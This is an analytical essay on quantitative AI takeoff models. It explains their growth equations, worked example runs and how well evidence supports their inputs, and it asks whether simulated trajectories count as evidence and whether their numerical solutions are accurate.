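# Which inputs of quantitative AI takeoff models need empirical grounding

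## What takeoff models calculate and what goes into them

A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects how fast AI capabilities grow once AI systems do part of the research that improves AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it, or beyond, and each model sets its own start and end points. A computer program works through the equations step by step to project capabilities, compute or economic output over time. The modeller uses this trajectory to find a date, such as when AI can do all coding, or a speed, such as how many years takeoff lasts.

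In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts how computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec later expressed this feedback loop as differential equations, and how recent models have borrowed their equations from growth economics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop as follows: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Chips have long had a similar loop, since better chips run better chip-design tools, so the existence of a loop is not enough to show that AI progress will accelerate on its own. The loop must be strong enough for self-sustaining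 acceleration, meaning growth in AI capabilities that speeds up even though outside inputs such as human labour and compute stay fixed.

Compute is the quantity of arithmetic that computers perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI companies use it to train models, to run experiments with new methods, and to run finished models (inference). Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles if a new method gets the same result with half the compute. For example, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A, so doubling either one doubles effective compute. An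 elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

### The growth law

Most takeoff models share a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. L is research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β is positive and represents how ideas get harder to find as A rises.

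Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, L, this rate falls as A rises. For A to grow at a steady rate, L has to grow too, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. That ratio is the return to research, r. In Jones's account, a growing population supplied the extra researchers.

Takeoff models let AI supply them. Suppose AI systems do all the research and C is the compute that runs them. If efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice the work, so L = C · A. Putting this into the law gives:

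dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If C is fixed, the sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, the growth rate falls.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With invented values of 0.5 for λ and 0.4 for β, that factor is 0.93. If the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many doublings fit into slightly less than four years, and the curve goes vertical. If β is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something left out of the equations must take over before the curve goes vertical.

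The derivation depends heavily on the step L = C · A, which leaves out human researchers. The step also uses A, a measure of how efficiently one can train a model, to determine how many copies one can run, and it treats higher quality as equivalent to greater quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under the Jones law some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks.

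Ord sees the same gap but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats the law as something of a lower bound, because it describes AI that becomes cheaper to run without becoming smarter. Which of them is right depends on how capable the AI is when the model starts. Progress would bring at least the equivalent of more copies if the AI already matches the best human researchers, but if it is less capable than they are, the law can count work that many mediocre copies may be unable to do.

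Cunningham and colleagues avoid the substitution by splitting the loop into three links: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1. Using L = C · A amounts to assuming that the last two multiply to exactly 1, so the condition reduces to λ/β > 1.

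### One run, worked by hand

The easiest run to follow is the one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation, starts the clock when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on and only software improves. (Software here means A in a broad sense that takes in better data and fine-tuning.)

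The model has three main parameters. The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress quickens when the AI researchers start work. The return to research, r, decides whether progress then gathers pace or loses it, and here it already includes a discount for the compute that experiments need. The distance to limits is the number of doublings left before software can improve no further. A fourth and less important number, p, reflects how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. The program then repeats four operations:

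1. Double the level of software.
2. Move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it when r is above 1.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, set so that r reaches zero at the limit.

Forethought uses a recent software doubling time of three months and a median speed-up of 8, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Its median for r is 1.2. The run below uses these values with a limit 36 doublings away, which is within Forethought's range, and a p of 0.3, chosen only for illustration.

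| Doublings completed | Software level (start = 1) | Months elapsed | Length of next doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 days | 1.20 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.1 | 10 days | 1.00 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4.1 | 11 days | 0.80 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 6.8 | 19 days | 0.60 |
| 23 | 8.4 million | 11.2 | 47 days | 0.43 |

The year contains 23 doublings, which equals nearly six years of software progress at the old pace of four doublings a year. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so the year equals a little under three years of overall AI progress.

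The acceleration stops after six doublings, when r has fallen to 1. If the pace had stayed at its initial level, there would have been 32 doublings in the year. With these inputs, then, progress is fast because it starts fast, and r mostly determines how soon it slows. A higher r or a more distant limit would change that.

To allow for uncertainty, Forethought runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). It estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress will. Forethought tells readers not to trust the exact numbers.

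### Three larger models

Forethought's model begins with full automation. Three larger models also cover the period leading up to it. They keep the same growth law but replace L.

Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and it is the starting point for most later work. Its main output is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year. Davidson acknowledges that the 20 per cent threshold is fairly arbitrary.

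At each timestep, the program multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run to get that run's effective compute. A fixed mapping converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. The program calculates how much the three factors grow as a result, and the next timestep begins. In software research, a blend of human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments replaces L.

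The user has to supply:

- the training compute that AI would need to do every cognitive task with the algorithms of 2020;
- the FLOP gap, which is the factor in effective compute between 20 per cent and 100 per cent of tasks;
- the growth of investment before and after the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential;
- the returns to software and hardware research;
- the degree to which tasks AI cannot yet do hold up the rest.

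In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if human investment alone drives it and about 5 once AI helps, so the feedback loop accounts for more than half of the speed. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code for the public version of the model, introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, and ran 10,000 random samples. In those samples, the median takeoff lasted about three years and the median date for full automation was 2043. Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster since then than Davidson's inputs implied, so the 2043 date is now mainly of historical interest.

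Epoch AI later built its own model, described in *GATE* (2025), which puts the loop inside a whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. Effective compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Research spending in dollars replaces L. The model's outputs include economic growth, consumption, investment, the split of compute between training and inference, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Epoch AI's documentation lists 35 parameters with default values, from the size of the world's labour force to the maximum efficiency software could reach.

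Davidson's program moves forward one period at a time using fixed rules for investment, whereas GATE searches for the entire path of saving and investment that maximizes a representative household's welfare over time, as a benevolent planner with perfect foresight would. By default, this planner knows from the outset that AI will eventually automate every task, so investment in the early years of a run can look quite unlike today's, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, and trusts the broad pattern more than the figures.

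The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the AI 2027 forecasters, starts from measured AI performance, whereas Davidson and GATE start from comparisons with the human brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The AI Futures Model extends the trend in time horizons to the point at which the forecasters think AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and that point determines the effective compute required. In an April 2026 update, they estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

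The AI Futures Model replaces L with research effort, the product of two quantities. One is the rate at which a company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. The other is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model estimates the date of full coding automation and the time from there to superintelligence. It also has a version of the accelerating case. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of research taste, better taste alone can speed up progress without more compute. The forecasters say that only some of their values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. They also report that their median date for full coding automation is roughly three to five years later than in their earlier model, and that changes to the modelling shifted their views more than new evidence did.

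### What supports each input

Takeoff models have two kinds of input: numbers and structural assumptions, which are choices about the form of the equations. Changing the equations can move a forecast by years. The power law is one structural assumption. Ord shows that if dA/dt were proportional to A · log(A), A would outgrow every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, a possibility the power law rules out. He also points out that standard models have no term for generation time, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, although A cannot become infinite in finite time unless generation time shrinks towards zero.

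The numbers in these models rest on very different kinds of evidence. Some come from published statistics, while others are inferred from related data. For example, Epoch AI bases its estimate of how well research effort scales on the history of the chess program Stockfish. Forethought bases its initial speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute AI companies devote to their own research, so modellers who need that figure have to guess.

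The table sorts the main inputs by the best support they currently have. The most important inputs are not the best supported. In Epoch AI's experience, GATE's results depend most on the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap and the returns to research, and none of these is in the top row.

| Present support | Inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measured series | Growth of the stock of AI chips; computation per dollar; staff numbers at AI companies; benchmark scores and time horizons; world output and labour force | Industry and company data, test results, official statistics |
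| Indirect estimate | Growth of algorithmic efficiency; compute of the largest training runs; return to software research (r); return to hardware research; losses from parallel work (λ); share of compute spent on experiments; elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ); trade-off between training and inference compute | Calculations from related data, often with few observations or from neighbouring fields |
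| Survey of experts | Initial speed-up from full automation; slowdown when researchers have less compute; gap in research taste between typical and top researchers | Small groups of AI researchers, in part supplemented by simple models |
| Author's judgement | Training compute needed to automate all tasks; FLOP gap; distance to the limits of software; growth of investment after "wake-up"; share of compute that runs AI researchers; time horizon equivalent to full coding automation; rate at which AI research taste improves | Loose anchors such as the human brain, or intuition |
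| Structural assumption | Power-law form of the growth law; one number for all research progress; AI labour proportional to efficiency (L = C · A); smooth progress without jumps; fixed mapping from effective compute to tasks; no separate input for data; no generation time; investment by fixed rule or by a planner with foresight | Convention, simplicity or ease of computation; Tadepalli and Ord propose alternatives to some |

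## Whether a simulated trajectory counts as evidence

Many inputs to takeoff models are guesses, so it is fair to ask whether anyone learns about the future by running them. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. A run only draws consequences from the model's equations and inputs.
2. Drawing consequences adds no information about the world.
3. Therefore a trajectory is no evidence about the future beyond the evidence for the equations and inputs.

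The conclusion is right about forecasts, because a simulated trajectory has no support beyond the evidence for its inputs. But people do not know everything that follows from their beliefs, so running the model can still change what they ought to believe. Some uses of a run need no evidence for the inputs.

### Runs as arguments

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that a simulation run only draws consequences from its assumptions. In his view, every run corresponds to an argument, with the starting values and the rules of change as premises and the computed values as the conclusion. His example is a simulation of a piece of gum swinging from a ceiling. The premises give the gum's initial angle and speed and a rule for calculating both a moment later, and the conclusion gives its angle and speed at every later moment. A patient person could in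 principle do the same steps on paper and learn just as much.

In the run of Forethought's model above, the premises are the chosen inputs and the rules for updating the doubling time and r, and the conclusion is that software doubles 23 times in the first year.

Beisbart treats the result of such a run as a conditional statement that if the premises hold, software doubles 23 times. A modeller can accept this statement without believing the premises, but has to believe them to conclude that software doubles 23 times.

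Computers round numbers, and programs replace continuous change with small steps, so the output is not exactly what follows from the original equations. Beisbart accounts for rounding by weakening the conclusion to the claim that the real quantities are approximately equal to the computed values. He treats going from the program's small steps back to the continuous equations as a further inference by the scientist. Both moves require some reason to think the errors are small.

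A simulation run is still an argument when its inputs are randomly sampled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that some philosophers do not count Monte Carlo methods as simulations at all, because the randomness need not represent anything in the system under study. In Forethought's model, the random draws represent the authors' uncertainty about the inputs. Their estimate of about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year therefore follows from the equations and the input ranges they chose, not from an observed frequency.

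A reader who doubts a model's equations has to adjust its estimate. Suppose the model's estimate is a 60 per cent chance of a given amount of progress. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the equations are adequate, and a 20 per cent chance of that much progress if they are not, her own probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40 per cent.

### Runs as experiments

If running a simulation were a kind of experiment, it would gather new information, and the sceptic's argument would fail at its first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe held in 2001 that a valid simulation is literally an experiment. They considered a simulation valid when certain formal relations hold between a base model, the real system and the computer running the program. In their view, the computer then serves as an instrument for detecting real phenomena,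 much as a telescope does.

According to the encyclopedia, however, few simulations are likely to meet these conditions, since nearly all of them rely on idealisations and approximations. Takeoff models have the further problem that nobody can check how the computer relates to an AI industry that has fully automated its own research, because no such industry exists yet.

Beisbart gives a more basic reason for denying that simulations get their evidential force from being experiments. An experimenter sets up or manipulates the system of interest and then observes it. Someone who simulates a fluid observes a computer, and can draw conclusions about the fluid only with the help of assumptions about it. Similarly, a takeoff modeller needs assumptions about AI companies, and these assumptions are the premises of the modeller's argument.

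Experimenters also often study stand-ins, and Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, give the examples of mice used in place of people and scale models of aeroplane wings in wind tunnels. In both cases the researcher needs an argument that the findings carry over to the real target. Parke, a philosopher of science, concludes that experiments have no general advantage over simulations and that any advantage depends on the context. For example, a simulation based on celestial mechanics represents the orbits of the planets better than any experiment could.

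In *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, Roush (2017) argues that an experiment is always superior to the corresponding simulation when other things are equal, and that this does not depend on whether the experimental object is made of the same material as the target. But she accepts that scientists rarely face such an equal choice, because many experiments are impractical or immoral.

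Takeoff models gain little from either position. The simulation of the planets is good because astronomers have tested celestial mechanics against many observations, and AI research has no theory with a comparable record. Even where measurements are plentiful, simulations may not be equally good evidence. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) examines simulations at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and derives seven requirements that are necessary but not sufficient for a simulation to stand in for an experiment. The paper also rejects claims that simulation and measurement have equal standing. Physicists at the collider can at least compare their simulations with real collisions, whereas takeoff modellers have no observations of the years after full automation to compare with theirs.

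So the claim that a run only draws consequences survives, with an allowance for computing errors.

### What people can learn from consequences

Drawing consequences from premises adds no information in the sense that running a program yields no new observations of AI, but people can still learn from it. Beisbart points out that people do not automatically know everything their existing knowledge implies, so a conclusion can be new to them even if the premises already contained it.

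For example, the worked run of Forethought's model has an initial speed-up of 8 and produces 23 doublings. Raising the speed-up to 16 gives only 27 doublings, because each doubling lowers r and the faster start therefore brings the slowdown forward. Halving the speed-up to 4 still gives 16. Someone who was sure of all the inputs but expected twice the speed-up to give twice the doublings, 46, would have to change her mind without any new data.

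The AI 2027 forecasters report that changes to their modelling moved their dates more than new evidence did. Such a shift is reasonable if the new model corrects a mistake about what their beliefs imply. If it only replaces one unsupported equation with another, the new date is no better supported than the old one.

A run can also count against its own premises because, as Beisbart notes, one can reject premises that lead to a conclusion known to be false. For example, an astrophysicist whose simulated universe looks unlike the real one may decide that she got the starting conditions wrong. Similarly, the unrealistic early investment in runs of GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, counts against its default assumption of perfect foresight. The evidence comes from observing real investment, but we need the run to know which observation to compare with the assumption.

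A trajectory can also inform people who lack the modellers' evidence. For them it can serve as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what other evidence shows. A patient relies on this kind of evidence when she trusts a doctor's prognosis without seeing the scans. Similarly, a minister who knows nothing about chip production can learn something from a trajectory if she has reason to think the modellers studied chip production carefully. Her evidence is only as good as theirs, so if they guessed an input, she is relying on that guess.

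Counting several takeoff models as independent evidence would be a mistake. If two models both produce a fast takeoff, they may agree because they use the same growth law, in which case their agreement is little evidence about AI.

### Winsberg's three features

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has examined how physical scientists come to trust simulations when they cannot simply check the results against data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises three features that he found in the resulting knowledge:

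- It is downward. Scientists start from an accepted theory and work down to a particular case, and the theory provides an important part of the justification.
- It is motley. Results also depend on approximations, coding tricks, deliberate fictions, hardware and laborious calibration.
- It is autonomous. Comparison with observation cannot fully justify the results, because scientists tend to use simulations where data are sparse.

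Weather forecasting shows how much work is needed even with good theory. Weather models start from accepted physics, such as the laws of motion and heat. Yet the six-hour forecast that Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand from physical equations and published in 1922 was wildly wrong. *Generation of Evidence in Simulation Runs* (Gramelsberger, 2011) describes how meteorologists have since the 1950s built many models and an international infrastructure for measuring, modelling and testing. Forecasters today also find out within days whether a forecast was right.

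Takeoff models combine very different sources, including the history of a chess program, comparisons with the human brain and a survey of five researchers. There is also very little data to check their trajectories against. Researchers can collect data on AI that does part of the research, but none exists for the period after full automation, when the trajectories differ most.

Takeoff modellers derive a trajectory from a general growth law, but Jones proposed his law for technology that human researchers produce. Its application to AI is disputed, and Tadepalli and Ord disagree even on whether it overstates or understates progress. Meteorologists can doubt a forecast without doubting the laws of motion, whereas takeoff modellers have to consider that the growth law itself may be wrong. Deriving a trajectory from that law therefore doesn't make it credible in the way that physics makes a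 weather forecast credible.

Frigg and Reiss show that the three features do not justify trust on their own. Their counterexample is real-business-cycle models, which economists use to explain booms and slumps. These models have all three features, since they start from equilibrium theory, do not simply summarise data, and rely on many simplifications and approximations. Yet economists do not generally regard their results as trustworthy, least of all when the models assume perfect competition and a single representative agent. GATE also has a representative household, so the comparison is fairly close. GATE therefore needs support beyond these three features, though the comparison does not prove it wrong.

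Winsberg told Frigg and Reiss that he meant the three features as facts any theory of simulation has to explain, not as a recipe for trust. Frigg and Reiss reply that models solved with pencil and paper raise the same problem, so simulation needs no new theory of knowledge. Winsberg answers that simulations are new in combining all three features.

The philosopher Wendy Parker instead objects that Winsberg's features suit the physical sciences, where theory drives the simulation. Fields without an established quantitative theory probably need a different account, and takeoff modelling is closer to those fields.

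Frigg and Reiss's position is the most useful for takeoff models. It leaves the ordinary questions of whether the equations describe AI research and whether the program solves them correctly. A simulation has no special status that could make up for failing on either.

### Four uses of a run

How much support a run needs depends on what it is used for. Four uses of takeoff models are easy to confuse because people can use the same chart for all of them.

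| Use | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Showing what assumptions imply | Code that follows the equations closely enough |
| Showing that a scenario is consistent | Reliable code, and inputs that conflict neither with each other nor with known facts |
| Refuting a claim that something is impossible | Reliable code, and premises that the person making the claim accepts or cannot rule out |
| Forecasting | Reliable code, and evidence that the equations and inputs are close to the truth, including under conditions nobody has observed |

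The comparison of speed-ups above is an example of working out implications. It would be just as correct if no AI company ever achieved any of the three speed-ups.

A simulated run can help a scenario writer check that a story is consistent with the growth equations. The worked run shows that the equations allow an AI company to make nearly six years of software progress in one year with a fixed stock of chips. But they also allow four years of progress if the speed-up is 4. Many incompatible scenarios pass this test, so passing it is only weak evidence for any one of them.

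A run can disprove a claim that something is impossible. Suppose someone claims that software progress cannot stay several times faster than today for a whole year unless r stays above 1. In the worked run, r falls to 1 after six doublings, yet the year still contains nearly six years of software progress at the old pace. So the claim is false if the equations and inputs are possible. Its defender can still deny that the initial speed-up could be as high as 8, and the dispute is then about the evidence for that number. But a run in which progress becomes very slow cannot show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, because other inputs might produce one.

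Forecasting needs the most empirical grounding, because it matters whether the conclusion is true. If the conclusion follows from the assumptions, it is at least as probable as all the assumptions being right together. With five independent assumptions that each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent. The forecast could also come true for other reasons, so 33 per cent is a minimum, and the run doesn't show how far above it the real probability is.

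Parker argues that precise numerical predictions may need stricter standards than predictions about the general behaviour of a class of systems. Epoch AI similarly trusts GATE's broad pattern more than its figures. This caution is of limited help with takeoff models, because even their broad pattern depends on numbers that researchers have not measured well. The most important part of that pattern is whether progress speeds up or slows down on its own, which in the basic growth law depends on whether λ is larger than β.

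### The dispute over formality

When Forethought published its model, a critic objected in the public discussion that the paper was far more formal than its evidence warranted. The critic's main example was the distance to limits, the input that fixes how far software can improve. The paper lists ways in which software might learn more efficiently than the human brain, and estimates many of the gains separately. For example, better data might help by a factor of at least 3 and plausibly 300, and fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm by a factor of 3 to 30. Together, the gains put the limits 4 to 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the brain. The paper then lowers the upper end to 10, because 12 seemed extremely high and some gains might have been counted twice.

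The critic asked why fundamental improvements should stop at a factor of 30 and not 3 million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The critic worried that hurried readers would see a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation and an economic growth model and greatly overestimate the evidence behind the headline forecast.

One of the authors replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper was about estimating the inputs. The author conceded that the figure for fundamental improvements was especially poorly grounded and that the real uncertainty was wider than the simulation allowed. The method was to ask people with relevant expertise to guess, then have others review the guesses. The author also deleted "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting "exactly how big" the explosion would be, and promised further warnings about guesswork.

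But the author thought the paper did contain some evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of progress at the recent rate would multiply efficiency by roughly ten billion, a larger gain than many technologies have achieved in their entire history. That gives some reason to expect progress to slow before it gets that far. The author also defended using explicit equations, because readers can see the reasoning, put in their own numbers and calculate the results. The author thought the predictions would have been worse without the simulation.

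The equations let us test the critic's own example. Replacing 30 with 3 million moves the limit about 17 doublings further away. If everything else in the worked run stays the same, the first year contains 28 doublings instead of 23, or about 3.5 years of overall AI progress instead of just under 3. This 100,000-fold change in the guess has a modest effect on the first year, although it has a huge effect on how far software can eventually improve.

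Another participant in the discussion had argued that an output is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so a plain guess might be better than a sophisticated calculation. The example shows that this rule is too simple, because a very uncertain input adds little error if the output barely depends on it, and finding that out takes a calculation. Explicit equations are therefore useful for working out implications, as the author held, but the critic was right about forecasting, because calculation can't show which limit is correct.

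One defender of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, described its quantitative forecasts as a check on beliefs the forecasters had formed in other ways. According to this defender, they started with general arguments that AI might soon matter enormously, wrote concrete scenarios to match, and then used the models to make sure the scenarios did not contradict reasonable assumptions about growth.

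Another participant objected that a forecaster who sets many parameters by hand can fit a trend to almost any scenario. This participant preferred METR's time horizons, which at least come from measurements that do not depend on the forecaster's intuitions. The defender answered that those measurements also need a good deal of interpretation, since METR's tasks are much better specified than most AI research work.

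If the defender's account is right, the models were a consistency check, and the value of such a check depends on how easily it could have failed. Parker makes a similar point about simulations in general, using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. On this view, we should ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. Comparing the output with the data is not enough to answer that.

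Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters initially give a scenario a 50 per cent chance of being realistic, and that a realistic scenario would pass their check 95 per cent of the time. If they have so much freedom in choosing inputs that an unrealistic scenario would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51 per cent. If an unrealistic scenario would pass just 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 83 per cent. Forecasters can make their check harder to pass by fixing the inputs before they see the trajectory and basing them on data that other people collected for other purposes.

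## Whether justification survives the step from equations to code

A growth law such as Jones's gives the rate of progress at every instant, but a computer can only calculate in separate time steps. Programmers therefore replace the law with rules that update each quantity from one step to the next. This replacement, called discretisation, can introduce errors that the equations do not contain, so someone who accepts a takeoff model's equations still needs a reason to accept its output.

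### What a fixed step does to an explosion

Euler's method is the simplest way to discretise an equation. The program calculates the current rate of change, assumes it stays constant for a short time step, moves forward by that step and recalculates the rate. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, pictures this as dividing the area under a curve into rectangles, each as high as the curve at the start of its interval. If the curve rises during the interval, the rectangle misses part of the area.

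Suppose the level of software, S, starts at 1 and grows according to dS/dt = S². This is the growth law for fully automated research when λ exceeds β by 1, a difference chosen to make the equation easy to solve. The exact solution is S = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

The initial rate is 1, so a step of 0.1 raises S from 1 to 1.1. The rate is then 1.1², or 1.21, and the next step raises S to 1.221. The table compares later values with the exact ones, and with those from a second equation, dS/dt = √S, in which the proportional growth rate falls as S rises.

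| Time | S² equation, exact | S², step 0.1 | S², step 0.05 | √S equation, exact | √S, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 4.29 | 5.53 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 6.13 | 9.55 | 2.25 | 2.22 |

At t = 0.9, the same method with the same step underestimates S by about 1 per cent when S grows at a rate of √S and by 57 per cent when it grows at a rate of S². The error is worst in the accelerating case because an underestimate of S also makes the next rate too low, so the shortfall compounds.

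The computed S² values also stay finite forever, whatever the step size, because each step adds a finite number to a finite number. With a step size of 0.1, the program gives about 16,250 at t = 1.5, where the exact solution no longer exists.

Policymakers often want dates from a takeoff model, and this error makes them too late. With a step of 0.1, S passes 10 just after t = 1.1 instead of at 0.9, and it passes 1,000 after t = 1.4 instead of at 0.999. If one unit of time is ten years, the first date is about two years late and the second is more than four years late.

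Halving the step removes 42 per cent of the error at t = 0.5 but only 22 per cent at t = 0.9. Once the steps are short enough, halving them should remove about half of the error, so these smaller reductions are a sign that the steps are still too long.

A better remedy is to shorten the steps as growth speeds up, which adaptive solvers do automatically. Another is to step by doublings instead of fixed periods. In the S² example, the first doubling takes 0.5 units of time, the second 0.25, the third 0.125, and so on. The whole series adds up to exactly 1, so the program computes the right date for the explosion.

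Forethought's program moves forward by doublings, which avoids the worst of the problem, but it still holds the return to research, r, constant during each doubling. In the worked run above, making the steps very small lowers the first-year total from 23 complete doublings to 22. The guessed initial speed-up matters much more than the step size, since halving it lowers the total to 16.

### Verification and validation

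Solving dS/dt = S² more accurately doesn't show that software progress follows that equation rather than dS/dt = √S. Engineers and climate scientists therefore distinguish verification from validation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines verification as checking whether the program's output approximates the true solution of the model's equations, and validation as checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose.

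Verification has two parts:

- Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended calculation. It would catch a programmer who had typed S³ instead of S².
- Solution verification checks that the intended calculation comes close enough to the true solution. It would catch a step that is too long.

One way to verify a solution is to compare it with a known exact answer, as in the table. Researchers often use simulations because they have no exact answer for the cases that interest them. They can still do a convergence check, which means running the program with shorter and shorter steps to see whether the output settles down, and how quickly. A takeoff modeller can do both checks. They could start by switching off human labour and holding compute fixed, in which case the program should reproduce a growth curve with a known formula.

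The main way to validate a model is to compare its output with observations. Where observations are scarce, modellers can test parts of the model separately. For example, a takeoff modeller can compare the projected stock of AI chips with the actual stock. A good match would support that part of the model but would not test the return to research.

According to the encyclopedia, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues criticized the term "validation" in 1994. They argued that validity is a property of logical arguments, and that calling a simulation validated may make people overconfident in it.

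Winsberg's deeper objection is that the two activities are hard to separate. In his view, modellers rarely begin with equations shown to be right. They compromise between the best description of the system and one that a computer can handle, then adjust the equations and the method of calculation together until the results are good.

The encyclopedia cites a case from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. The meteorologist Akio Arakawa devised a discrete operator for simulating the atmosphere that keeps numerical errors from building up and breaking the simulation. When modellers choose equations partly to cancel discretisation errors, an exact solution of those equations could fit the atmosphere worse than an approximate one. It is then unclear what separately verifying the solution would achieve.

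This counts against Frigg and Reiss's view that the accuracy of a solution is a purely mathematical question. How much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. A date that is two years late may be accurate enough for a history of the century but not for a law that must take effect before AI companies automate their research.

Takeoff modellers also simplify their models to make them easier to compute. The AI Futures Model, for example, makes assumptions about how companies divide compute between experiments, training and inference instead of calculating the best division. One of its developers said in a public discussion that the team had expected this to matter less than other problems, and that calculating the best division might make the model harder to solve.

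This case is much milder than Arakawa's. As long as nobody has adjusted a takeoff model's equations to offset its numerical errors, shortening the time step is still a clean test of the calculation. Frigg and Reiss's two questions are therefore still useful for these models, even if Winsberg is right about models of the atmosphere.

### The checks that modellers have published

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model works in discrete timesteps, but the main text of Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* does not give their length.

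The instructions in the code's public repository, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, list commands for comparing cautious, best-guess and aggressive inputs, ranking the inputs by their influence, and running Monte Carlo simulations, but none for a convergence check. The four reports Epoch AI describes on the model's website also vary the inputs. Two are Monte Carlo analyses, one ranks the parameters and one compares scenarios. Drawing 10,000 random samples would not show that the timestep was too long, because every sample would use the same timestep.

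AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains its model briefly and refers readers to an interactive website for more detail. When a visitor changes an input, a server solves the model's differential equations again. In the public discussion, a developer mentioned a trade-off between speed and time resolution, and said that the graphs of very fast takeoffs already look a bit piecewise linear (they seem to consist of straight segments). The cause may only be that the website plots few points, but solving the equations with a coarse time step also produces straight segments, and it causes the most error in very fast takeoffs.

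No published step size or convergence check turned up for either model, so readers cannot tell how large the numerical error is. The developers may have run such checks without publishing them, and nothing suggests that this error drives either model's headline results.

Epoch AI publishes a warning that GATE's search for the best investment path becomes unreliable for some ranges of inputs. It advises users who get a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the output changes substantially.

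This test can expose a search that jumps between wrong answers, but it can miss a steady bias. In the S² example with a step of 0.1, raising the starting value from 1 to 1.01 moves the computed value at t = 0.9 from 4.29 to 4.44. That small change doesn't look suspicious, but the correct values are 10 and 11.1.

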